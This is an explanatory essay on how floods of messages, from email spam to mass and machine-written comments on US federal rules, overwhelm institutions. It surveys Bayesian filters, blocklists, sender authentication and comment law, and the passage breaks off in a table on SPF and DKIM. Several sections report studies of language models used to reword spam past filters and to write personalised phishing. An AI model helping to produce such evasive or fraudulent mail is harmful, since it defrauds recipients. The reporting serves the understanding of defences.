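# What email spam, robocalls, search spam and fake regulatory comments teach about floods of AI-written text

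## How floods of messages overwhelm an institution

Email providers, telephone networks, search engines and government agencies all take in messages from strangers. Over the past few decades, each has had to cope with floods, meaning more messages than it has time to read. Some floods come from fraudsters, and others come from people with a real grievance who send a campaign group's form letter at the press of a button. The receiver's difficulty is much the same either way, because its reading time stays fixed while the number of messages grows. These earlier floods are newly relevant because programs such as ChatGPT can write in seconds a fluent letter that used to take a person an evening.

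### Effort as a filter

For a long time, few institutions needed a defence against unwanted letters, because the effort of writing one kept numbers down. The effort was also evidence about the sender. Someone who spends an evening writing to a regulator about a pipeline probably lives near it, or at least cares about it. Economists call this signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises it, credentials are costly actions that separate more able candidates from less able ones. The separation works only while the effort or expense deters the people the reader wants to screen out. Once anyone can produce the signal without either, everyone does, and the reader learns nothing from it.

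The effort of writing was always a crude filter. It stopped frivolous people, but also busy people and those who write badly, and it let through any crank with time to spare. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes a similar point about books. Before printing, a scribe needed about a year to make a book, so hardly anyone wondered whether it was worth reading, though access depended on wealth and knowing Latin. Printing removed that filter. In 1545 the scholar Conrad Gessner was complaining of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books". The essay treats journals, whose editors chose what to publish, as the replacement, but the first ones were not founded in Paris and London until 1665.

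In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists fifty kinds of message that AI has made easier to produce, from insurance claims to patent applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that on one online job platform, applicants who put in more effort tended to submit stronger written applications before AI. Among applicants who used the platform's AI tool, those who put in more effort tended to submit weaker ones.

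### When writing becomes a hundred times cheaper

An office that has 40 hours a week for reading and needs six minutes to read a message properly can handle 400 messages a week. If it receives 300, of which 30 contain something it can use, it can read them all and have time left over. If the time needed to write a message then falls a hundredfold, from an hour to 36 seconds, and volume rises in proportion, to 30,000 a week, the office can still read only 400, or one message in 75.

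How much the office loses depends on the quality of the extra messages. If they are all junk, an office that reads at random will find a useful message about once every two and a half weeks, down from 30 a week. If the new messages are as good on average as the old ones, the office will find 40 useful messages a week, more than before, and leave another 2,960 useful ones unread. From the office's point of view this is fine, but a person with something useful to say, whose message was once certain to be read, now has a one in 75 chance.

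Readers do not pick at random, of course. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what they do instead, using the case of scientific papers. Each author has a reputation, ρ, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it without checking, or check it and use it only if it is right. Using a correct paper brings a value V, using a wrong one does damage D, and checking costs c. Checking beats ignoring when ρV is at least c, and it beats trusting when (1 − ρ)D is more than c. So readers check the authors in the middle, those for whom

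c/V ≤ ρ < 1 − c/D,

and they ignore everyone below that band and trust everyone above it. When writing gets cheaper, more papers compete for the same hours. The hours become more precious, c rises, and the band shrinks from both sides.

Kuhle illustrates the model with V = 1, D = 2 and reputations spread evenly from 0 to 1. With those values and the office above, the hundredfold fall in cost leaves a band from about 0.659 to 0.671, so the office ignores or believes nearly everybody on reputation alone.

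The result reverses if the attention needed for a check falls faster than the cost of writing. In the model, the band depends only on the available attention times the cost of writing, divided by the attention one check takes. A tool that cut a check from six minutes to 3.6 seconds would put the office back exactly where it started. Whether such a tool exists varies a lot by field. The O'Reilly essay describes volunteer software maintainers who receive plausible AI-written bug reports and must do most of the work of validating a report to find out whether it is real.

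Two of Kuhle's assumptions fit poorly outside science. The first is that volume rises in proportion as messages become easier to produce. This describes spammers better than citizens, since few citizens have a hundred times as much to say. The second is that readers know who the author is. An email provider or a regulator often doesn't, and reputation is a weak guide where anybody can use someone else's good name.

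### Notice and comment

A private office may decide to ignore strangers. A US federal agency writing a regulation generally may not. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 it has to follow a procedure known as notice and comment, which the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out in roughly these steps:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
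2. Anyone interested may comment, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. The comments go into the docket, the public file of that rulemaking.
3. The agency reviews the comments and may change the proposal.
4. It publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.
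5. People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step.

Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that the Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not explicitly require them to respond. For decades, judges treated silence on an important objection as a sign of poor reasoning. In 2015, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the Supreme Court described answering "significant comments" as a procedural duty in its own right. Levin defends this duty, arguing that a written answer lets a court check that the agency considered the point, gives the losing side an explanation, and sometimes stops the agency from making a mistake.

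Agencies must answer only significant comments. The National Law Review quotes a 1973 ruling that a comment must first pass a "threshold requirement of materiality". A single request can pass it. The D.C. Circuit (2021), the appeals court that hears many such cases, upheld a Federal Communications Commission order on radio spectrum except on one point. It sent that point back because the agency had not adequately answered broadcasters who had asked it to reserve a small part of the band for mobile licensees.

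Comments on a proposed rule are not votes, and the *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov says that one well-supported comment "is often more influential than a thousand form letters". In statements attached to the *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) of the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, two senior fellows disagreed about whether the numbers should count at all. Richard Pierce argued that the number of comments for or against a rule does not reliably measure public opinion and should play no part in the decision. Nina Mendelson agreed that rulemaking is not a referendum, but pointed out that many statutes require agencies to weigh values as well as facts, and that a large response can warn an agency of resistance it had not noticed. Mendelson seems right that a surge is worth looking into, though this falls well short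 of treating the totals as a poll.

Agencies can also skip the procedure. The Act exempts some kinds of rule, and lets an agency skip comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that agencies cited good cause for about 71% of the major interim final rules it reviewed (rules that take effect first, with comment invited afterwards). *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes an administration stretching the exceptions in order to deregulate quickly, and does not mention floods of comments.

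### Three kinds of harm

Floods of messages do damage in three ways, and a defence against one may not help against the others. Most directly, useful messages get lost. Randolph May, who had filed comments in every federal rulemaking on net neutrality for fifteen years, wrote that the number of form comments in 2017 often made a search for relevant data "well-nigh impossible".

A flood of comments can also be mistaken for public opinion. The number of comments may sway an official. Even if it doesn't, people who believe the number matters will feel cheated when the agency decides against the apparent majority. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) lists damage to the perceived legitimacy of rules among the main risks.

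The evidence that floods of messages strain staff time is more mixed. A 2023 tax proposal on digital assets drew 44,821 posted comments, and some senders said they had used AI to write theirs. In GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), Internal Revenue Service (IRS) officials said that AI had added to the workload, but that the volume of comments had not substantially changed their timetable because they had enough staff at the time.

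A flood of messages can take up readers' time or give a false impression of how many people hold a view, and either harm can occur without the other. Ten thousand copies of one letter take little time to read once software has grouped them, but a newspaper can still report them as ten thousand objections. Nobody counts bug reports as votes, but they can still take up a maintainer's week.

### Four properties that people confuse

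Complaints about "fake" or "spam" comments often fail to distinguish between four properties of a message. Each can occur without the others, as these invented examples show.

| Property | Meaning | A comment with this property only |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | Software produced the wording | A wheelchair user gives a chatbot notes on inaccessible bathrooms, checks the result and signs it |
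| Duplicated | The text matches others exactly or nearly | Five hundred truckers each send a letter that one of them wrote, with real figures on what a rule would cost |
| Falsely attributed | The named person did not write or approve it, or does not exist | An engineer writes a sound analysis and files it under a neighbour's name |
| Worthless | The receiver can do nothing with it | A retired teacher writes an original, heartfelt letter about the wrong rule |

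The Administrative Conference of the United States gives separate advice for mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It expects that an agency may sometimes rely on a comment it knows to be computer-generated or falsely attributed. If the attribution is false, the agency should put an anonymised copy in the docket, because the argument may still be good. IRS officials similarly told GAO that they must consider unique comments whether or not AI generated them. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would therefore help less than people hope, since it would flag the wheelchair user's comment but not the engineer's.

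### Four families of defence

Receivers have tried a great many defences, and nearly all of them belong to one of four families.

The most familiar approach is to judge the text. A spam filter scores the words of an email, and de-duplication software groups messages that differ only slightly in wording. The IRS has de-duplication software, but its officials told GAO that AI writes a different comment for each person even when everyone is making the same point, and that the agency has no way to identify comments written with AI.

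A receiver can instead identify the sender. Sender authentication checks that a message or call comes from the domain or number it claims, and sender reputation scores the sender on past behaviour. The puzzles that website visitors solve to prove they are human show that a person is present but don't identify that person.

Other defences try to restore some of the deterrent that was lost when messages became easy to write, by making them more expensive or riskier to send. Examples include a fee per message, a credible threat of prosecution for using other people's names, and pressure on chokepoints, which are services such as card processing that many abusers need and few firms supply.

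The last family changes how much volume counts. The Administrative Conference of the United States suggests that agencies welcome one submission with many signatures in place of many identical ones, and consider posting a single representative copy. If a thousand letters count no more than one, there is little point in sending a thousand. This only works if senders believe it, and Pierce thought the whole problem came from the public's belief that the number of comments matters.

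### False positives

Any defence that sorts messages will get some wrong. A false positive is a legitimate message that the receiver wrongly treats as spam, fake or machine-written. If a filter rejects 1% of legitimate messages, an office that receives 300 legitimate messages a week loses three of them.

Three errors a week in a mailbox are usually just a nuisance, though one might be a job offer. The owner can check the spam folder, and the sender can telephone. When a federal agency fails to address an important comment, a court can block its rule, as the Supreme Court did in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed one ozone plan for 23 states. Commenters warned that if some states dropped out, the agency would have to reassess which pollution controls were worth their cost. Litigation eventually removed 12 of the states.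 The final rule provided that the plan would continue in whichever states remained, but the EPA did not explain why the same controls still made sense. Five justices halted the rule's enforcement against the challengers while the case continued.

The EPA had received those comments but answered them inadequately, which the majority considered much the same as losing them. A comment discarded by a filter gets no answer at all, and an agency can't easily tell in advance which comments are safe to discard. Justice Barrett, dissenting with three colleagues, reviewed the same record and accused the majority of embellishing what the commenters had said, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Nine justices with months to consider the record split over whether anyone had raised the point, so a filter is unlikely to detect it.

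If an agency discards the wrong comment, a court may strike down its rule, whereas letting a junk comment through wastes only a few minutes. An email provider can reasonably filter much more aggressively than an agency can. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that agencies flag comments they have identified as computer-generated, or store them separately, and note this in the docket.

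## Email spam filters that read the message

In early May 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, advertised its newest machines over the Arpanet, the US government network that preceded the internet. The message was possibly the first spam. Gary Thuerk, the marketing representative behind it, wanted to reach users on the west coast. Sending it was laborious. According to Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*, somebody had to type in the addresses from a printed directory, and the mail program accepted only 320 of them. The rest spilled into the text of the message. *Stopping Spam*, by Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, puts the number of recipients at about 400.

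The defence agency that ran the network called Thuerk's boss to complain, and told users that the advertisement was a "flagrant violation" of the rule that the Arpanet was for government business. Templeton thinks this reaction probably kept spam away for years. The network was small, everyone knew who had sent the message, and somebody had the authority to punish him.

None of that was true of Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards called newsgroups, where mass abuse began in 1994. That January, somebody posted a warning that "Jesus is Coming Soon" to every newsgroup, according to a timeline from the Internet Society (2017). On 12 April, the date that History of Information gives, two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their help with the US green card lottery, which anyone could enter by sending in a postcard. They had hired a programmer, whose script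 posted the advertisement to about 5,500 newsgroups one at a time, so readers saw it again in each group they opened. According to Techdirt's *Usenet Has To Figure Out How To Deal With Spam*, angry replies repeatedly crashed the computer that handled the couple's email, and their internet provider cut them off after three days. They later claimed to have made more than $100,000 from the advertisement, and set up a company to do the same for others.

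Arnt Gulbrandsen, a programmer, soon wrote the first technical countermeasure, a tool that cancelled such posts once somebody had spotted them. Ehud Gavron, a reader commenting on Techdirt's account, recalls that later cancelling programs looked for much the same text in too many newsgroups. Such a program only had to find copies, so it did not need to assess what a post was about.

### Why keyword rules failed

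An email recipient usually sees only one copy of a spam message, so early filters looked for suspicious words rather than repeated copies. MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) gives "Viagra", "FREE Offer" and "unsubscribe" as typical examples. It notes that legitimate messages sometimes contain those words and that spammers soon learned to write "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind before giving up on them. They worked well at first. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that a rule that only looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and flagged only 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam was much harder to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, they flagged more legitimate mail.

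Rules have another weakness, which Sahami, Dumais and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft had pointed out four years earlier in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. A rule usually sorts messages into junk and not junk without indicating how certain the result is. Most people would rather delete several junk messages by hand than lose one real one. They can act on that preference only if the filter produces a probability, which lets them require near certainty before a message goes into the junk folder.

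### How a Bayesian filter works

A Bayesian filter gets its probabilities by counting words in mail that people have already sorted. It takes its name from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Sahami and colleagues published their version in 1998. Graham's version of August 2002 made the idea popular, and it is simple enough to set out in full:

1. Collect one pile of spam and one of wanted mail. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each.
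2. Split every message into words, including the technical headers and formatting code that readers don't normally see, and count how often each word occurs in each pile.
3. Give each word a spam probability. If it occurs *b* times in a pile of *B* spam messages and *g* times in a pile of *G* wanted ones, then

   p = (b/B) ÷ (b/B + 2g/G).

   The 2 makes the filter more lenient, by counting each appearance in wanted mail twice. Graham kept every p between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave 0.4 to words that were new or very rare.
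4. When a message arrives, take the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5, and combine them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)].

5. Treat the message as spam if P is above 0.9.

Suppose the message is "Claim your free prize tonight". This example leaves out the headers, and the counts below are invented for piles of 4,000 messages each.

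| Word | Times in spam | Times in wanted mail | Spam probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim | 180 | 10 | 180 ÷ (180 + 20) = 0.90 |
| your | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 2,000) = 0.50 |
| free | 1,200 | 150 | 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 300) = 0.80 |
| prize | 380 | 10 | 380 ÷ (380 + 20) = 0.95 |
| tonight | 20 | 90 | 20 ÷ (20 + 180) = 0.10 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.0342. Subtracting each from 1 and multiplying the results (0.10, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.90) gives 0.00045. The combined probability that the message is spam is 0.0342 ÷ (0.0342 + 0.00045), or about 98.7%, so the filter puts it in the spam folder. "Tonight" lowered the probability, but not enough to change the outcome, and "your" had no effect.

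The formula assumes that each word appears independently of the others. This is false, since "prize" is more likely in a message that already contains "claim", and statisticians call this kind of filter "naive" for that reason. Sahami and colleagues conceded that their probabilities were probably not very accurate, but the filter only has to classify most messages correctly.

Counting also turns up evidence that people would be unlikely to think of. In Graham's mail, "ff0000", the code for bright red text, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

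### What the first filters achieved

Sahami and colleagues reported the first measured success of this method, four years after the green card posts. They trained a filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it caught 94.3% of the junk but misfiled 6.6% of the legitimate mail. Adding about 35 suspicious phrases, such as "be over 21", barely helped. They then added about 20 clues of other kinds, including the sender's type of domain, the hour of arrival and whether the message had come through a mailing list. With these, the filter caught 98.3% of the junk and misfiled no legitimate mail. Even in 1998, much of a good filter's accuracy came from information other than a message's wording.

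A harder test used everything that one person received in a week. The filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories of little importance, and the third was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam". The researchers had set the filter to flag a message only if it calculated a probability above 99.9% that the message was junk. That is the right threshold for someone who thinks losing a real message is 999 times as bad as reading a junk one.

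Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. He measured this on his own mail, which was unusually easy to recognise because it was full of words like "Lisp", the name of a programming language, that spammers had no reason to use. But other people also had good results. Coding Horror's *Some Plan(s) for Spam* reports that a Bayesian filter reached 95% accuracy within a day of being installed and nearly 99% after two months.

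By August 2003 the internet provider AOL had released Bayesian filters to its customers. A working defence had reached ordinary mailboxes about nine years after the first mass abuse and five years after the method was published.

### Misspellings, padding and pictures

Spammers responded within months. Graham (2003) examined each of their tricks in *So Far, So Good* and found that most made spam easier to catch.

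Misspelling a word gets spam past the filter only until a few messages with that spelling have been marked as spam. If the spammer in the example above writes "pr1ze", a word new to the filter, its spam probability is 0.4 instead of 0.95. The message then scores about 73% and reaches the inbox. But once five such messages are in the spam pile, "pr1ze" has a probability of 0.99, because nobody spells it that way in wanted mail. The same message then scores 99.7%, higher than the correctly spelled version. In Graham's own filter, "Viagra" scored 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Spammers were all using the same misspellings, so a filter soon had enough examples of each.

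Padding a message with innocent words worked little better. Most random dictionary words are new to the filter, so they score close to neutral and seldom make the list of fifteen. Passages from books and news stories resemble neither spam nor the recipient's usual mail. To make padding work, a spammer would have to know what each recipient normally writes about. One advertisement got past Graham's filter in 2002 because by chance it mentioned the programming languages Perl and Python. A filter trained on a non-programmer's mail would probably have caught it.

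Some spammers put their text inside an image, where a program that counts words cannot read it. But the email still needed formatting code and a web address to display the image, and both were strong evidence of spam. Graham was describing one inbox in the first year of the contest, so his conclusion about images may not have held everywhere.

Graham thought spammers were likely to succeed only if they rewrote the whole message in ordinary language. In 2003 this looked impractical. It is hard to advertise mortgages without the words "mortgage", "lenders" and "refinance", and spammers needed substitutes that earlier spammers had not already used up. The programs that sent spam could insert random words or break up suspicious ones, but they could not reword a sales pitch, which Graham wrote "would take AI".

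Graham also expected polite spam to sell less, because he thought the people who respond to spam need capital letters and exclamation marks to persuade them. A few spammers had already tried a minimal version, a line of plain text inviting the reader to look at a website. These messages made up most of the 0.3% of spam that Graham's filter still missed.

### Learning from the "report spam" button

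Filters could keep up with these tricks because users kept sorting mail for them. Graham had proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for ordinary messages and one for spam. Each click adds a message to the filter's examples of ordinary mail or spam and updates the word probabilities, so the filter can adapt to a new trick without anyone having to notice it and write a rule against it.

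A provider can keep a separate pair of piles for each user or combine everyone's. Graham favoured separate ones at first, because a spammer whose wording got through one person's filter wouldn't know whether it would get through another's. Combined piles let filters catch new spam sooner. In 2003 Graham suggested that users share lists of suspicious words and of websites that spammers advertised, and that filters classify messages only when a person opens the mailbox. By then thousands of other people would probably have seen the same spam, and some of them would have reported it. New users' filters would also need little training.

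A provider with millions of mailboxes is well placed to pool spam reports, but pooling helps only if the spam one person reports has something in common with the spam the next person receives. Until recently it nearly always did, because spammers sent everyone the same text with minor changes. If software writes a different text for every recipient, a report is much less useful for predicting the wording of the next message, though it can still identify the link in the spam and the computer that sent it.

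Good filters did not discourage people from sending spam, as Graham had predicted they would because spam that nobody reads makes no money. By 2005, spam was more than two thirds of all email, according to Goodman and colleagues. *Damn Spam* (Specter, 2007) put the volume at more than a hundred billion messages a day. When volume rises, more spam reaches the inbox even if filters stay equally accurate. Greg Olsen of the email company Sendmail pointed out in InformationWeek's *Our Take* that a filter that lets through 10% of spam lets through twice as many messages when the volume doubles. A fall in the catch rate from 99.7% to 99.4% also doubles the spam in the inbox.

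### What happened when spam became fluent

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave spammers the rewriting tool that Graham had thought they could not get. The best evidence of how widely they adopted it comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

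Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a program wrote a given email, so Hao and colleagues treated everything sent before ChatGPT's release as human-written. If a detector of machine-written text flags 1% of those older emails, it presumably misclassifies 1% of human-written emails in general. If it flags half of later emails, most of the increase must come from AI. Hao and colleagues ran three such detectors and also tested them on AI-written emails of their own. All three showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one put the AI-written share of spam at 51% or more by April 2025.

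The share was much lower for business email compromise, at about 14%. In these attacks, a fraudster poses as a colleague or boss and asks for a payment. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, says in *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here's How to Get Ready* (Craig, 2026) that the attacks often begin with research into the company's finances and reporting lines. Writing the email is probably a small part of the work, so fraudsters gain less by automating it.

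Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that AI-written spam emails were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors. Some were rewordings of one another, which suggested to the researchers that spammers were testing variants to see which did best, as advertisers do. The AI-written emails conveyed no more urgency than the human-written ones, so spammers were apparently using AI to say the same things in better English.

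The 51% figure comes from spam sent to customers of one company that sells spam protection, most of them in countries where English is widely spoken. The estimate also depends on human spammers writing in 2025 much as they had in early 2022. If their style changed, some of the apparent rise could be an error. But a detector set to avoid false alarms misses some machine-written text, so the true share may well be higher.

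A more serious limit is that the sample includes only emails Barracuda detected, so it cannot show how many others got through. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025), Hao said spammers were mainly using AI to evade filters and remove mistakes. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao added that better writing makes spam harder to detect. Both claims are plausible, but the published estimates measure how common AI-written spam is, not whether it evades filters. In 2026, Cidon more cautiously said only that the polish had "likely" helped.

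The same estimates do show that filters still catch a lot of fluent spam. More than half of the spam Barracuda was stopping in April 2025 was machine-written. If polished English were enough to get past a modern filter, AI-written emails would have become rarer in the sample instead of growing to a majority of it.

### Whether more spam now gets through

When researchers had a language model reword spam, at a cost of 0.17 cents per email, the filter SpamAssassin classified up to 73.7% of the reworded messages as legitimate. A simpler attack, which swapped words using a dictionary, fooled it at most 0.4% of the time. This supports Graham's view that rewriting was the trick most likely to succeed, though SpamAssassin is only one filter. Rewording a message also doesn't change its sender or links, which a large email provider can check against reports from other users.

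A language model can also serve as the filter. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, could detect phishing, which is email fraud that usually aims to get the recipient's password. The model classified 97.25% of 381 emails correctly and raised no false alarms. The paper also found that phishing emails produced entirely by AI had a success rate of 54%, the same as those by human experts.

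The test produced no false alarms, but it was too small to rule out an error rate that few people would put up with. If a filter wrongly rejected 0.8% of real mail, a person who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would lose one every two or three days. Even if all 381 emails in the test had been legitimate, such a filter would have had about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes. Some of the 381 were phishing, so the chance would have been higher.

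Other recent work suggests that AI-written phishing is dangerous because it can be tailored to each recipient, not because it is fluent. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers searched the web for information about each of 7,700 participants and had a model write each one a tailored email. These emails cost very little each and got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The advantage was the same whether a person or a model had written the generic version, so good prose alone seems to have helped the sender little.

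Tailored emails also differ from one another, so a filter that looks for copies can miss them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) gathered 3.8 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 through the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition. Removing exact duplicates and emails with missing parts left 2.9 million, or 76.4%, so a program that deleted only exact copies would have removed less than a quarter of the collection. AI didn't necessarily write the rest, because an old-fashioned template that inserts a different name into each email also produces texts that don't match exactly.

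None of this shows whether the average inbox contains more spam than it did before ChatGPT. Cidon told Craig in February 2026 that there are no reliable, up-to-date public statistics on cybercrime trends, and that large technology companies and their customers hold most of the relevant data. Providers' published catch rates also call for some caution, because providers know only about the spam they stopped and the spam users reported. They don't count a fraud as a miss if it was so convincing that nobody reported it.

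In 2025 Cidon nevertheless told Shein that AI-written spam was no cause for concern as long as it remained text. One reason is that modern filters examine much more than the wording. Cidon's group has found that models trained on an email's text and metadata (technical details such as where it came from) can detect phishing effectively. Graham held a similar view by 2003. He estimated that filters could catch most spam of the time from the headers alone, and that spammers would find the link hardest to change. A spammer can now produce a thousand versions of a sales pitch for almost nothing, but each version still has to come from somewhere and give the reader some way to respond. A public comment on a proposed rule sells nothing and needs no link, so the agency has less to examine.

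## Blocking and authenticating email senders

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of the IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet) that had sent them spam. According to Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, word of the list spread quickly, and many network managers wanted to use it to refuse email from those addresses. Rand and Vixie made this easy by letting any mail server check an address against the list. Other people soon set up similar lists, now usually called blocklists.

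### How a mail server uses a blocklist

Suppose a computer with the address 192.0.2.99 tries to deliver a message, and the receiving server uses a blocklist named bad.example.com.

1. The server reverses the four parts of the address and adds the name of the list, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
2. It looks up that name in the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers normally use to turn a website's name into an IP address.
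3. If the address is on the list, the reply is a code, usually 127.0.0.2, often with a short note of the reason. If the address is not on the list, the directory has no entry for it.
4. The server refuses the connection, or adds the result to an overall spam score.

The server can do this before it has received a word of the message, so the spammer's choice of wording makes no difference.

Anybody can run a blocklist. A good-practice guide from the RFC Editor, which publishes the internet's technical standards, explains that some operators publish their lists free, some charge for access, and some companies keep a list only for their own use. Levine warns that a manager who relies on someone else's list gives that person some control over the server. A few operators closed their lists by listing every address on the internet, so any server still using one of them would have refused all its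 mail.

A more common problem is a wrong listing. Several senders may share one IP address, and Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that the behaviour of any of them affects the reputation of all. A small firm's email can therefore be blocked because of a stranger who uses the same address. The firm then has to persuade the list's operator, with whom it has no contract, to remove the address. Virus Bulletin (2012) reports that the good-practice guide told operators to publish their criteria for listing and removal and to answer removal requests quickly. Its most controversial advice was that mail servers should avoid lists that charge for removal, a practice that lets operators make money from wrong listings.

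### The McColo disconnection

Blocklists act on one computer at a time, but in November 2008 two network companies cut off a large share of the world's spam at once. McColo, a hosting company in California, had customers who ran botnets, networks of infected PCs that send spam on instructions from a central machine. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that the Washington Post showed its evidence to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both withdrew their service. On 11 November six major botnets lost contact with their controllers.

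Spam fell immediately, though estimates of the drop vary. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* cites an early figure from IronPort, an email security company, that volume fell 41%, from an average of 190 billion messages a day in October to a rate of 112 billion. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam, put the drop at 70%.

On 15 November, McColo found another network willing to connect it. According to the blocklist operator Spamhaus, the connection lasted only a few hours, but the botnets sent spam again during that time. The spammers then rebuilt elsewhere. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) shows that spam volume was back to its old level by the second half of March 2009, four months after the disconnection. Google suspected that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or holding back some of their capacity to avoid exposing another host.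 Later shutdowns achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered within a month of the loss of a host called 3FN, and within two days of the loss of another, Real Host.

Clayton studied the effect of McColo's disconnection using the records of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The number of messages caught by the provider's blocklists fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Some customers' servers also rejected mail to addresses that did not exist. These rejections stopped 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection and about 50,000 afterwards. McColo's botnets had apparently been sending the spam that was easiest to stop, so a provider that relied on these simple checks would have seen less benefit than the headlines suggested.

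### The CAN-SPAM Act and the do-not-email list

Congress had already tried to deal with spammers through the CAN-SPAM Act of December 2003. The act covers email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, according to *FTC Declines to Create Do-Not-Email Registry*, by the lawyers Altorelli and McGovern (2004). The law lets companies send unsolicited advertisements, but they must not disguise where a message came from or mislead people in the subject line. They must also include a postal address and stop writing to anyone who opts out.

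Such a law mainly restrains senders who are willing to obey it. In 2003, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, examined more than 1,000 spam messages and judged that 84.5% were deceptive on their face or advertised something illegitimate. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) concluded that spammers were "essentially anonymous" and could hide from both police and filters. The Act did not stop the growth of spam. According to Google's review of early 2009, spam volume set a new record in 2008, as it had every year before.

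The Act also told the FTC to plan a do-not-email list. The agency's do-not-call list for telemarketers was a success, and Congress wanted to know whether the idea would work for email. The five commissioners unanimously advised against it. They considered three designs:

- A list of individual addresses would give spammers a directory of addresses that worked. The FTC thought it would become the "National Do Spam List".
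- A list of domains (the part of an address after the @) whose owners did not want spam would have no effect.
- A service through which all advertisers had to send their mail, and which would drop anything addressed to people on the list, might do terrible damage to the email system.

In every case the FTC could not have identified most of the people who broke the rules. One critic told eWeek that such a list would be like a "do not break into my house list", since email had no accountability.

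The FTC's inquiry drew 7,147 public comments about the list. More than 6,000 were form letters from members of the National Association of Realtors, who opposed the list. In a footnote, the agency counted the form letters, summarised their argument, and gave separate totals for 40 organisations and 797 individuals.

The FTC's commissioners wanted the industry to make it impossible to falsify where an email came from before anyone considered a list. If companies could not agree on a method, the FTC might eventually require one.

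### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC check

An email has two sender addresses. One is the return address on its "envelope", which mail servers use and readers rarely see. The other is in the "From" line, which readers do see and which is part of the message itself. Email's original design let senders write anything in either place. Three checks now make this harder.

**SPF**, or Sender Policy Framework, lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the computers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope's return address and checks whether the connecting computer is on it. Wong and Schlitt (2006) published the first version as an experimental standard, *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in E-Mail*.

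With **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs the message with a secret key and names the domain it is signing for. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from the DNS and uses it to check that the signature is genuine and that the signed parts haven't changed.

**DMARC**, or Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance, links these results to the "From" line that the reader sees. A message passes if it passed SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in that line. The domain's owner also publishes a request that receiving servers handle failing messages as usual, treat them as suspicious or reject them.

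Suppose a fraudster who owns the domain mailer.example wants to impersonate a bank that uses bank.example. The fraudster could forge a bank.example address in the "From" line, or register a lookalike domain, bank-billing.example, and use it for everything. The table compares the two approaches.

| Check | Forged "From" line | Lookalike domain |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Pass, for mailer.example | Pass, for bank-billing.example |
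| DKIM | Pass, for mailer.example | Pass, for bank-billing.example |
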